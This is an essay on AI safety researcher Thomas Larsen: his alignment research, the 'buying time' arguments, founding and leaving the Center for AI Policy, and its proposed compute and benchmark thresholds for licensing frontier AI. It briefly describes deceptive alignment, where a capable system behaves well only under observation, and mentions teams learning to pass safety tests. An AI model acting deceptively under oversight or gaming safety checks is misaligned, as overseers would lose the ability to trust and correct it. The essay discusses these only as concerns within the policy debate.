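# Thomas Larsen and the founding of the Center for AI Policy

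## From alignment research to the case for policy, 2022 to early 2023

Thomas Larsen, an AI safety researcher, attended the MATS training programme in 2022 and founded the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, in 2023. According to MATS's biography, Larsen later joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and co-wrote its AI 2027 scenario.

Before moving from research to lobbying, Larsen publicly argued for something close to that move. In late 2022, Larsen proposed, with figures, that a large share of alignment researchers should stop doing alignment research. Several people who knew the field well replied that this was a bad idea, and their replies show which assumptions the argument depended on.

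### Some terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers of modern systems train a large network on data, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until the outputs score well, rather than writing those aims in code. A system can score well in training for reasons that later lead it to act in ways its developers did not intend. Larsen worried most about deception, where a capable system behaves well under observation because good behaviour serves some other goal.

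Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time or, in a bill, the systems the law covers. Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Developers can estimate it before a training run starts, which makes it a convenient measure for drafting rules. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. Larsen listed it among CAIP's proposals in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (2023).

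### Technical work

Larsen began with computer vision research in Michigan, then joined the 2022 round of SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. Larsen's mentor was John Wentworth, who studies what kinds of agents tend to emerge across many environments.

That summer Larsen co-wrote *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, an explanation of recent theory about neural networks. It starts with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always sat at the end of a game level. The training fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and going to the end of the level. If someone then moves the coin, where the agent goes depends on which functions the network learns most readily, and the theory offers a way to calculate this.

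Write f(x, θ) for the network's output, where x is the input and θ the parameters. If training moves the parameters only a little from their starting values θ₀, then

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The gradient now works as a fixed list of features of x, and training reduces to linear regression on those features. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀), measures how similar two inputs are to the network before it has seen any data. The wider the network, the less its parameters move in training and the better the approximation gets. In the limit of infinite width, the matrix K of kernel values gives every possible set of labels y a prior probability proportional to exp(−½ yᵀK⁻¹y). To predict how a trained network will treat new inputs, one holds the training labels fixed, tries different labels for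 the new inputs and looks for the most probable set.

In principle, that answers the coin question, but the authors admitted that it offered "not too much" for alignment. The theory describes a trained network as a combination of basic functions, some of which the network learns more easily than others. In their example, the less easily learned functions were all sine waves, and they found it very hard to express "is this network deceptive?" in terms of such functions. One of them later tested the method against a small network trained on five data points, and some predictions were badly wrong.

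After MATS, Larsen worked as a technical researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which looks for a mathematical account of goals and agency. The source for the order of these two positions is a 2023 guest biography on the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show, a podcast. Larsen also contracted for OpenAI, according to the Center for AI Policy's staff page.

### The survey with Eli Lifland

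In August 2022 Larsen and Eli Lifland, later a colleague at the AI Futures Project, published *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. It took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote roughly 85% of it. They described the problem, the approach and the number of people for about two dozen groups and research agendas, and usually added a blunt opinion. They expected mistakes and cited Cunningham's Law, that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one.

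They sorted the agendas in two ways. A chart plotted groups by how hard their leaders thought alignment was and whether they hoped to solve it directly or to have AI systems do much of the work. A table separated conceptual from applied research, with MIRI, Wentworth and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) at the conceptual end and OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research at the applied end.

Larsen estimated around a 70% chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks; Lifland estimated 45%. Larsen's median date for AGI was about ten years away, too soon for much theoretical research to become useful. For instance, Larsen admired infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical treatment of agents that are part of the world they reason about, but gave it less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in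 time. Larsen would have been far more optimistic about it with a longer horizon.

Larsen's later case for policy is already visible here. Commenting on Anthropic's interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing from its internals, Larsen wished the company would publish less, because "buying more time is just more important than knowing more about safety right now". Larsen reasoned that the number of safety researchers was growing exponentially, so most of the work would happen just before AGI, which made delay very valuable. Larsen also thought it about 80% likely that making the first AGI safe would take more than a year of extra development, which some company would have to accept while its rivals continued. Larsen wrote that if there were a feasible way to put the world on a safe path without using AI, it would probably be best to stop all AI safety research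 and work on that. According to Larsen, MIRI thought policy was even more hopeless than technical alignment.

The survey's mistakes prompted people to correct them, as Cunningham's Law predicts. Rohin Shah of DeepMind listed what the company's alignment researchers were doing, and Larsen updated the entry. Staff or former staff of two other organisations corrected the entries on their own groups. David Krueger, who ran a laboratory at Cambridge, called the absence of academic groups a "glaring oversight", and the finished version has entries for Krueger and several other professors. Readers went on using the survey as an introduction to the field. It is a good record of what Larsen believed in 2022 but a less reliable one of what the groups were doing, particularly in universities.

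### Buying time

On 5 November 2022, Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Wasil and Jimenez had recently run a small strategy retreat that included staff from AI companies. The three wrote that a few months earlier they had urged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem, but that they had since changed their minds.

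They assumed that AGI would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years and that current approaches to alignment would probably fail. They also thought alignment researchers varied so much in ability that the best might be worth more than 50 or 100 median ones. A median researcher who could delay AGI by a year would therefore contribute more that way than by doing research, because everyone, including the best researchers, would get another year to work. A year gained just before AGI would be the most valuable, because the field would be bigger, researchers would know what kind of system they had to align, and AI assistants might make each year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable.

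The authors proposed to seek delay through the companies. They believed that the arrival date depended largely on how worried people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were, and on whether those people had something practical to do about it. They expected worried staff with a plan to scale up more slowly, publish fewer advances and agree not to race. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and wanted to reduce that to 50%, with the rest buying time.

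A commenter called Emrik expressed the multiplier as a formula. If N equally good researchers have T years left until AGI, one who does research for that whole time contributes T researcher-years, while one who instead delays AGI by d years contributes N × d. With 300 researchers and ten years left, a person contributes more by delaying AGI if they can delay it by more than about 12 days.

Delaying AGI by twelve days may be harder than it sounds, as Linch pointed out under Wasil's cross-post of the essay. Perhaps 300 people worked on alignment, and perhaps 30,000 on making AI more capable. If one person can cancel out only one other person's share of that progress, ten years of effort delays AGI by about three hours. Three more hours for each of 300 researchers adds up to a tenth of a researcher-year, while the same person could have spent all ten years on research. Someone trying to delay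 AGI therefore needs about a hundred times that leverage to break even. That much is conceivable, because a few people at a company decide what it trains and publishes. But the essay supported its case with only a rough calculation in a footnote, which estimated that one hour of a researcher's time would produce 1.5 to 5 hours of research and was already being revised.

This argument also depends heavily on short timelines. If forty years were left, Emrik's break-even point would rise from 12 days to about 49. Companies whose culture matters in 2022 might be irrelevant by then, and slow theoretical work would have time to produce results.

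The objection Larsen took most seriously was that if the more careful companies slowed down, a less careful one might overtake them. Larsen and colleagues guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead. They were willing to accept some of this risk because they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all.

The follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, appeared a week later. It gave priority to direct outreach to AGI researchers, demonstrations of alignment failures in existing models, and events that brought safety researchers and company researchers together. It also suggested promoting shared safety standards and attacking the alignment proposals that companies were relying on, but none of its ideas involved legislation.

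Shah answered the list item by item under *Ways to buy time*. Shah thought that about half of the ideas would do harm if many people tried them, and that the way to do the other half was to join a safety team at an AI company. Shah had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two had done so without a clear flaw. Shah therefore expected large-scale outreach to spread bad arguments, and doubted that a slowdown based on false beliefs would help.

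Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essays appeared, considered buying time a high priority, but he worried that a whole community devoted to persuasion would be tempted to exaggerate and would lose its ability to think clearly. He also thought that telling people how powerful AGI would be tended to make them want to build it.

Another commenter, Mau, complained that the authors had overlooked government, and pointed out that the United States has a discretionary budget of about $1.5 trillion and hosts the leading companies. The authors had conceded that they had little experience of governance work and even less of thinking about government. In November 2022 they argued for delay but did not explain how a legislature might bring it about.

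### Wentworth's objections

In January 2023 Larsen debated the essay with Wentworth, with Wasil moderating. Wentworth's main complaint was that the plan didn't name specific decisions to influence. He argued that someone selling software to hospitals should find out who at each hospital approves the purchase and talk to that person. Likewise, someone who wants AI regulation should skip the mass movement and work out which congressional staff would write the law, which swing votes would pass it and which officials would enforce it. He thought convincing random employees of AI companies might do some good, but very little per hour of effort.

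Larsen agreed with most of this but thought that good decisions by leadership mattered so much that even an indirect way of improving them was worthwhile. Larsen believed that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees and that good arguments would therefore spread through the company. Asked for a concrete case, Larsen imagined an ordinary OpenAI employee who notices during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman, stops the run and tells the leadership. OpenAI warns DeepMind, both companies stop scaling, and they use their lead of perhaps six months to solve alignment. The only thing Larsen wanted OpenAI to do immediately was stop publishing capability advances.

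Wentworth doubted that anyone could make organisations of more than about a hundred people behave so sensibly. He argued that staff get rewarded for visible achievements, so if a company adopts a safety test, product teams will learn to pass it. Larsen replied that people chasing promotion would still avoid a step that everyone knew to be lethal, though he said he held this view weakly.

Elon Musk became convinced early on that AI was dangerous, and responded by helping to fund OpenAI. Wentworth feared that more publicity might similarly lead the US government to race China. Larsen accepted that raising alarm was "a double edged sword" and preferred to concentrate on the companies. He turned to Congress only later in 2023, with CAIP and a policy essay. This approach fits Wentworth's advice about naming the decision-makers better than anything in the November essays does, but it also risks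 the government response that Wentworth feared.

### The split since then

The balance of the field has shifted a long way towards what Larsen and colleagues wanted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts policy, governance and advocacy at about 500 full-time staff, growing by roughly 30% a year. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 100. Technical research grew from 300 to about 600 over the same period, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to about 45%. The count covers organisations known for AI safety and misses many academics. It also counts model evaluations as technical work, although the 2022 essay treated them as a prime example of buying time.

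Some researchers now think that too few people still work on the original problem, or at least that outsiders overestimate how many do. Nguyen and Barnett (2026) wrote in *PSA* in June that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they listed were ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most of the rest did indirect work such as evaluations, risk assessment and policy. They did not call this a mistake, and they later described their original title as unnecessarily provocative. A long reply under *PSA* put the number doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, arguing that improving the honesty or supervision of current models teaches lessons that will carry over to stronger ones. The two counts differ mainly because the writers disagree about whether those lessons will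 carry over.

The premise that alignment is very hard has also lost some adherents. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job in the belief that current methods were good enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer considers such confidence premature. The essay's other premise, that AGI would arrive within 5 to 15 years, implies a window starting in 2027.

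## Starting and leaving the Center for AI Policy

CAIP opened in June 2023 with four volunteers. None had any political experience, according to a May 2025 fundraising appeal by Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who joined as legislative director. The Center for AI Policy (2023) announced itself on LessWrong that August, with Larsen as executive director, Jakub Kraus running operations and Olivia Jimenez as chief of staff. Jimenez had co-written the "buying time" essay with Larsen.

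Sources give Larsen different titles. On the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, the Center for AI Policy called Larsen CEO and did not mention Jimenez. MATS's biography lists Larsen as the center's founder, and elsewhere Larsen is listed as a co-founder. These titles all seem to describe the same job.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) got its first money from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fund run by Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Lightspeed's main backer was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed most of that Lightspeed round's awards, which came to $9.62 million, but the list does not name CAIP, so the size of its grant is unclear. CAIP kept its other donors' names private, but its website described them as individuals, several of whom had made their money in the dot-com boom or at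 hedge funds. It refused money from companies that build AI but not from their shareholders, and Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic.

### Choosing to lobby

Most AI governance groups in 2023 did research or built credibility to use later. CAIP wanted "significant, shippable policy now" because, according to its website, hundreds of experts had just warned that AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, and very few researchers were telling policymakers about this or proposing laws.

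Lobbying can do harm in ways that research mostly can't. A failed research project wastes some time, but a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan, and a successful one can leave a bad law behind. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement argued that legislators get very little feedback on their mistakes. The commenter said that a start-up with a bad idea goes out of business, while a bad law stays in force and keeps doing damage, so people who propose laws should look much harder for side effects beforehand. The commenter complained that CAIP's website didn't discuss any.

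CAIP registered as a 501(c)(4), a US nonprofit status that allows extensive lobbying, so it could endorse candidates and urge Congress to pass particular bills. This status cost it a good deal of funding, because donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes and many foundations and donor-advised funds won't give to 501(c)(4)s. In 2025 Green-Lowe was still trying to set up a sister organisation with the more usual 501(c)(3) status, which a donor had promised to support, but the application was held up at the IRS.

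Green-Lowe argued that only Congress is both strong enough to overrule companies worth billions and able to make decisions that last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023, and the federal government can override a state, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws. Green-Lowe wrote this two years after the founding, and the Biden order came after CAIP had made its choice, so the founders' reasoning in 2023 may have been somewhat different. Because laws last, a badly drafted one is hard to get rid of. Congress is also slow. Green-Lowe called the 2023–24 Congress historically unproductive and said almost nothing had passed.

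The founders were in a hurry because they thought they had a "policy window". Green-Lowe later dated that window to spring 2023, when warnings from people such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman alarmed Congress. In Green-Lowe's view, the AI safety movement wasted the window because it had neither a concrete policy nor a lobby to support one. If that is right, CAIP started just as the window was closing. By 2025 Green-Lowe no longer expected to pass the group's draft law in any particular year. The plan was to make congressional staff comfortable with the draft, so that they would turn to it after a disaster or under pressure from a mass movement. This is fairly close to the strategy of storing up influence that the founders had wanted to get away from, although they had also spoken of building a coalition for the future.

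CAIP told EA Forum readers that it had also decided to be "explicit about extinction risk with policy makers". It believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, in effect buying time by law, and it would have been hard to ask for such powers without explaining why they were needed. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, a Politico article from early 2024, Bordelon reported that critics saw talk of extinction as a well-funded diversion that would raise barriers for small AI firms and draw attention away from job losses and discrimination.

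Green-Lowe got a mixed reception in congressional offices. Many staffers had never heard that AI might be catastrophic, and some became interested once someone explained the argument calmly. But any mention of banning or pausing work on superintelligence tended to draw "blank stares" and end the meeting. The two reports on AI that Congress wrote in this period mentioned existential risk only in footnotes, to dismiss it as lacking rigorous evidence.

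### Doubts before the launch

A commenter on the LessWrong announcement asked Larsen why other organisations were holding back from legislation, and how CAIP would avoid the "unilateralist's curse". This problem arises when many well-meaning people can each take the same risky step alone, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everybody. Suppose twenty people consider a project that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who notices that nobody else has acted on an obvious idea should therefore consider that others may have examined and rejected it.

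Larsen replied that they had talked to many people in AI governance before launching, partly because of this worry. They thought CAIP might do damage by clashing with other groups' work, making political blunders or making AI a more polarised issue. Some senior people doubted the project for these and other reasons. Larsen said CAIP was taking advice from people with Washington experience and generally trying to be cautious, and he offered to share more in private.

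Asking others for their views helps with the unilateralist's curse only if their answers could have stopped the project. Larsen didn't say publicly how many people had opposed it or what had outweighed their objections. The first half of the question, about why the other groups were waiting, also got no public answer. But if everyone in the field had to consent before anyone could lobby, probably no one ever would, and Larsen believed there was little time.

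CAIP was also still consulting academics, small AI developers and civil society groups. When another commenter asked who its expert advisers were, Larsen said CAIP had not yet asked them whether they were willing to be named. Some developers of open models gave unfavorable opinions in the comments.

One reader also complained that the name "Center for AI Policy" implied a standing in the field that the group had not earned, and feared that it would make things harder for others working on AI policy. The name was easy to confuse with that of the Center for AI Safety, which registered its first lobbyists at about the same time.

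### The handover

CAIP advertised for a government affairs director and a communications director, with applications due by 30 October 2023. Bordelon reported that it registered its first lobbyists late that year and spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the year's last three months. Green-Lowe wrote that shortly after the first professional hires, in winter 2023, much of the original volunteer team quit and moved on to other projects, which left CAIP short of people again.

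Green-Lowe was speaking as executive director by 9 April 2024, so Larsen must have handed over the role between the August announcement and that date, after at most ten months in charge. Larsen does not seem to have published any account of the decision. In April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander introduced Larsen to readers simply as the former executive director of the Center for AI Policy. By then Larsen was forecasting at the AI Futures Project.

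After CAIP closed, a former employee wrote that people there had different ideas about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. The employee did not name them. Of the four people in the LessWrong announcement, Green-Lowe and Kraus were still on the staff in May 2025, and Larsen and Jimenez were not. This does not establish why Larsen left, because neither Green-Lowe nor the former employee linked him to the disagreement, and CAIP had other early volunteers.

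Larsen did sit on the board at some point. Impala, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists Larsen, Nate Soares and Jeffrey Ladish as the three board members. Soares is president of MIRI, where Larsen used to work, and Ladish runs Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Civic Intelligence's *Nate Soares*, a page of data from tax returns, lists Soares as an unpaid CAIP board member for the 2023 tax year only. If Impala took its list from the same return, the list covers June 2023 to May 2024, and Larsen was running CAIP for part of that time. An undated biography of Larsen on CAIP's website is slightly better evidence that he stayed on the board after he stopped running CAIP, because its address ends in "bod", presumably for "board of directors", and it gives him no staff title. How long he kept the seat is unclear.

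### CAIP under Green-Lowe

Green-Lowe took over the management, the hiring and most of the fundraising while continuing to write CAIP's draft law. The first full version came out in April 2024, and a second, meant to appeal more to Republicans, followed a year later. The staff did not reach ten until January 2025. Green-Lowe estimated that CAIP had averaged about six full-time people over its life.

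By May 2025, CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP saw most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. But 406 meetings over nearly two years is about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members, so the claim can be true only of a fairly small group of staff, or of the last few months.

The number of meetings is weak evidence of influence, since an office can agree to one out of politeness. Green-Lowe's better evidence is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, though none of the bills passed. Some of these edits would have strengthened a safety office's powers or protected its officials' financial independence. Green-Lowe didn't name the three offices because that would have broken Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim.

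CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only organisation listed as supporting the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe found it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed the bill. In February 2025 CAIP brought student teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks to staffers. Congressman Bill Foster toured the exhibits for half an hour.

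### Why the money stopped

According to Green-Lowe, in 2024 CAIP could raise a year's salary in about an hour but needed about 80 hours to find someone to hire. Some donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. The accounts partly support this. For what appears to be CAIP's first financial year, Impala lists revenue of $673,200 and expenses of $301,500, which left more than half the income unspent. In the 2023 announcement, however, CAIP had said that it was short of funds and that about $150,000 would pay for another full-time employee.

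Then in 2025 funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, two large funders of AI safety work, turned CAIP down, as did the Long-Term Future Fund and several others. MIRI also declined, although its president had been on CAIP's board. Green-Lowe said none of them offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. CAIP needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 in the bank. It closed later that year.

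Green-Lowe put much of the blame on funders, who in his view spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. The former employee set out to make a similar argument but gave CAIP's own mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funders. Several of these people thought CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. The reorganisation that followed fixed only some of these problems. The former employee still thought that funders held advocacy to too high a standard because they feared that a bad campaign would polarise the issue or use up policymakers' patience.

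Commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal offered other explanations. One who worked in government relations suggested that press coverage linking advocacy groups to their donors had frightened the donors off. Another suspected that funders who had money in AI companies, or whose friends did, would avoid groups trying to slow those companies down, but was not confident that this had hurt CAIP.

A general dislike of advocacy can't be the whole explanation, because CAIP was already an advocacy group in 2024, when donors were generous. CAIP's reputation or the funders' view of Washington may have changed afterward, but with no specific criticisms on record, it is hard to say which mattered more.

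Larsen and the other founders bear some responsibility for how exposed CAIP was to a drop in funding. They chose a tax status that ruled out many donors and a goal that might take Congress years to act on, and they started without anyone who knew Washington, so CAIP had to pay for that experience. If the disagreement about direction goes back to the first winter, it also dates from the founding period. But most of the hiring came after Larsen left, as did the decision to build a staff of ten based on 2024 donations. When donations fell, CAIP had enough cash for about five weeks.

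## Deciding which AI systems need a licence

CAIP wanted Congress to set up an agency that could refuse permission to train or release a dangerous AI model. Such a law has to define which models need permission. The first definition CAIP published, in August 2023, covered far more models than its website suggested, and Larsen dropped part of it during the argument that followed.

### What the agency would do

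Larsen described the agency most fully in a personal essay on the EA Forum in September 2023. They thought there was a significant chance that alignment would turn out to be very hard. They cited a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which they read as giving about a 40% chance that AI safety is harder than the Apollo programme. Apollo took around a million person-years, and fewer than a thousand people were working on AI safety. Larsen also thought there was a more than 20% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by 2030. If alignment was that hard and such AI came that soon, companies might well build something dangerous before anyone knew how to control it, so the government needed a way to foresee this and stop it.

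In October, Larsen (2023) put a shorter version to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Larsen asked for a registry of advanced AI chips that would list each chip's location, owner and use, and the size of the cluster it belonged to. Building powerful AI requires a great many of these chips, so an agency that knew who owned the largest clusters would know where to look for such systems.

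Before developing or deploying a new frontier model, a company would have to apply for a licence. The agency would decide whether the company's planned safety and security measures would protect well enough against both misuse and misalignment. In the September essay, Larsen added that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until there was a strong argument that it was safe. Because no definition would pick out exactly the dangerous models, the licensing proposal called for a broad one that the agency could revise, with a fast-track form for software that plainly posed no catastrophic risk, such as weather models and most recommender systems.

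In an emergency the agency could order a company to stop. In severe cases it could suspend dangerous AI development altogether, and the president and eventually Congress would then confirm the suspension. Larsen's proposal to the advisory committee was a milder power to pause particular projects until safeguards were in place. The proposal also described the danger as a threat to national security and never used the word "extinction", despite CAIP's stated policy of being explicit about extinction.

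Other countries could build dangerous AI too, so Larsen proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set safety standards for national regulators, limit how much computing power anyone could assemble without monitoring, and support several lines of safety research. Larsen thought the American lead and the West's control of the chip supply chain left time to start with domestic regulation. The proposal also included export controls strong enough to "cripple" the ability of uncooperative countries to build advanced AI. Wentworth had worried that alarm about AI would push the United States into a race with China, and Beijing could easily see a policy like this as part of such a race.

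### Why Larsen did not back an immediate pause

Larsen wrote the September essay for a week of debate about pausing AI, but they didn't want a pause yet. They expected a six-month pause only to delay training runs that companies had already scheduled. Companies would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, then train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. A year-long pause would slow progress slightly and end in a bigger jump. Larsen thought some of the delay would last, because progress helps companies raise money for further progress. OpenAI, for example, found it much easier to raise money after GPT-4. Larsen wanted an eventual pause that would last until there were robust safety measures, but the government did not yet have the means to enforce one.

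One reader replied that the size of the jump depended on the chip makers. If a pause led Nvidia to cut its research budget and its manufacturer TSMC to postpone a factory or two, fewer chips would be available when the pause ended. The same reader thought safety research might be most productive when models were close to being dangerous, so a jump could use up the most valuable time. Larsen had made much the same point about the last year before AGI in the "buying time" essay. Another reader doubted that anyone would lift a serious pause all at once. Governments could raise the compute limit in steps and test models at each one. That would remove much of the problem, but it would require an agency that could measure compute and enforce a limit, which is roughly what Larsen was asking for.

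### Trusting the regulator

Larsen expected people to object that the government would regulate AI badly. He and his colleagues answered that federal safety rules had made cars much safer, and that the proposed agency should bring in experts from industry and universities and keep updating its standards. To stop companies from capturing the agency, they proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules and an office charged with defending the public interest. Independent judges would rule on licences, and the agency's head would have to publicly report any disagreement with them. If Congress thought a new agency was too much, it could adopt parts of the scheme or assign them to an existing agency.

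These safeguards would help against a regulator too friendly with industry, but not against one with political aims of its own. One reader imagined officials putting their politics into the definition of "safe", for instance through what counts as a toxic output, so that only firms that shared their views could run large models. Conflict-of-interest rules wouldn't apply, because no company would have captured the regulator. Another reader found the policy hard to judge because its merits depended almost entirely on the regulator, and asked for an illustrative line, such as a ban on language and biology models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Larsen had already proposed some lines in August, which gave him reason to be wary of proposing more in September.

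### The August 2023 definition

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) appears to have used four tests to define frontier AI, and meeting any one of them was enough for a model to count. Most of the numbers come from comments under CAIP's LessWrong announcement. Two of the tests were a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test for language models, and training on a trillion tokens (word fragments). The other two were a parameter count, which a critic gave as 80 billion and Larsen as 70 billion, and a training cost. The only figure for the cost is $10 million, from a commenter who may have been quoting CAIP or suggesting their own number.

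Other groups had proposed similar numbers. In a piece carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024), the blogger 1a3orn quoted a Center for AI Safety proposal with thresholds of 80 billion parameters, 70% on MMLU and 10²³ FLOP. The Future Society, a think tank, had a category that started at 68% on MMLU.

Critics on LessWrong pointed out that the token test alone covered nearly every language model of the previous six months. The developers of Falcon, MPT, Qwen, StarCoder and several others had all used at least a trillion tokens. The MMLU threshold was also low, since dozens of further-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 already scored above 70%. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, returned 3,276 results. One critic wrongly claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was within a factor of ten of the token limit. By the critic's own figures, its developers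 used two billion captions of slightly under 20 tokens each, which is less than 40 billion tokens, or under 1/25 of the limit.

Larsen explained in a reply under the Center for AI Policy's announcement that the Center had set the MMLU threshold just above Llama 2's score of 68.9%. The Center saw little point in regulating weaker models when anyone could use Llama 2 instead, and thought someone might plausibly turn a model above that level into something dangerous. This is a sensible way to choose a benchmark score, but it made no difference while the token test still covered Llama 2. Larsen conceded that the reasoning applied only to the benchmark, and soon removed the token test.

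Larsen's main defence of the definition was that it set out which models the agency would have authority over, and that the agency would not forbid most of them. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the definition had to be wide. Existing open models would be exempt, and plainly harmless models would get the fast track. CAIP also planned to move to a tiered system in which developers of weaker models would have to report them but wouldn't need a licence.

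A critic replied that an agency with thousands of applications would either scrutinise them all, and become so unpopular that Congress abolished it, or approve them all without reviewing them. Another critic, gallabytes, expected the agency's rules to be years out of date, which might hold back new safety techniques. A defender of the plan couldn't think of a safety technique that a regulator would plausibly ban. But if every large training run needed approval, large safety experiments would need it too. Much of this depends on whether the fast track would have been fast, and nobody in the discussion had much evidence about that.

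Larsen did intend to restrict some open development. They thought it was dangerous to release the weights of frontier models, and feared that if governments ever halted AI progress, people would carry on from the best open model. They were still confident that the proposals would not impede "the vast majority of AI developers". Larsen wrote in another reply on the Center for AI Policy's announcement that, after complaints, they had changed the website to say that the rules would apply to a few technical labs "and people working with their models". Most AI development then used small systems such as image classifiers, so the claim may have been true of AI as a whole. It was much less true of language models, since people had downloaded the most popular version of Llama 2 more than 500,000 times.

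The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Larsen thought existing models probably couldn't cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government to be able to refuse a licence well before any model could. Some critics didn't believe language models on anything like this scale could take over. To them, nearly every application to the agency would be wasted effort, however quickly it was approved.

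### How a compute threshold goes out of date

One commenter suggested keeping only the training-cost test. Another replied that the same money buys a more capable model every year because chips and algorithms improve. That commenter proposed a threshold in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements that get more capability from the same number of FLOP.

Larsen used the same idea in September, estimating that the compute needed for dangerous AI was falling about 2.5-fold a year while the compute available to companies was growing about fourfold. Together, these trends increased effective compute tenfold a year. The legal limit on unmonitored compute would therefore have to keep falling to stay below what dangerous AI required.

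If dangerous AI needs C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will need C/rᵗ after t years. It drops below a fixed threshold T after

t = log(C/T) / log r

years. Suppose that dangerous AI needs 10²⁷ FLOP today. The table gives the time until a developer could build it without crossing a fixed threshold, at three estimates of r. The lowest comes from a commenter on CAIP's announcement and the highest from Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

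| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (commenter, 2023) | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 2.5-fold (Larsen, 2023) | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |

The starting figure of 10²⁷ is an assumption, and progress on benchmarks may not correspond exactly to progress in dangerous abilities. But at the sixfold rate, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ could be obsolete before an agency was fully staffed.

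If a licensing rule covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that trained a frontier model with less would not need a licence. The 70% MMLU test would probably cover that model, but it would also cover a huge number of cheap and harmless ones.

The commenter with the twofold estimate suggested lowering the threshold on a schedule, perhaps by half each year. But a falling threshold applies to more and more developers, and the commenter thought any effective rule would cover most people working with generative AI within five to ten years. Another proposal was to define frontier AI as a percentage of the best current performance, with an agency resetting the cutoff every year. That would keep the number of regulated developers small, but a model that was still dangerous could become exempt because others had overtaken it.

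Larsen preferred to let the agency decide. The September essay proposed an adjustable definition based on several rough measures, such as compute, parameter count, training cost and predictions of capability. Training tokens were no longer on the list. Letting the agency decide is probably the best of these options if the agency is competent, but the agency would have to know how fast algorithms were improving, and companies keep much of that secret.

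### The 2024 and 2025 bills

CAIP shifted its licensing target to more capable models while Larsen was still in charge. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (October 2023), the group backed the two senators' plan to license advanced general-purpose models "like GPT-4", which was much more capable than Llama 2.

According to 1a3orn's piece in Ben's Bites, CAIP had told an interviewer by January 2024 that it was trying to use "a scalpel". Its "high risk" category now started at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85% on MMLU, and developers could not release the weights of models in that category. 1a3orn objected that this would still have outlawed Falcon 180B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, and would keep open models permanently below GPT-4's level. The interview may have been *The Center for AI Policy talks government regulation*, an episode of The Bayesian Conspiracy podcast in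 which Green-Lowe and Kraus spoke for CAIP.

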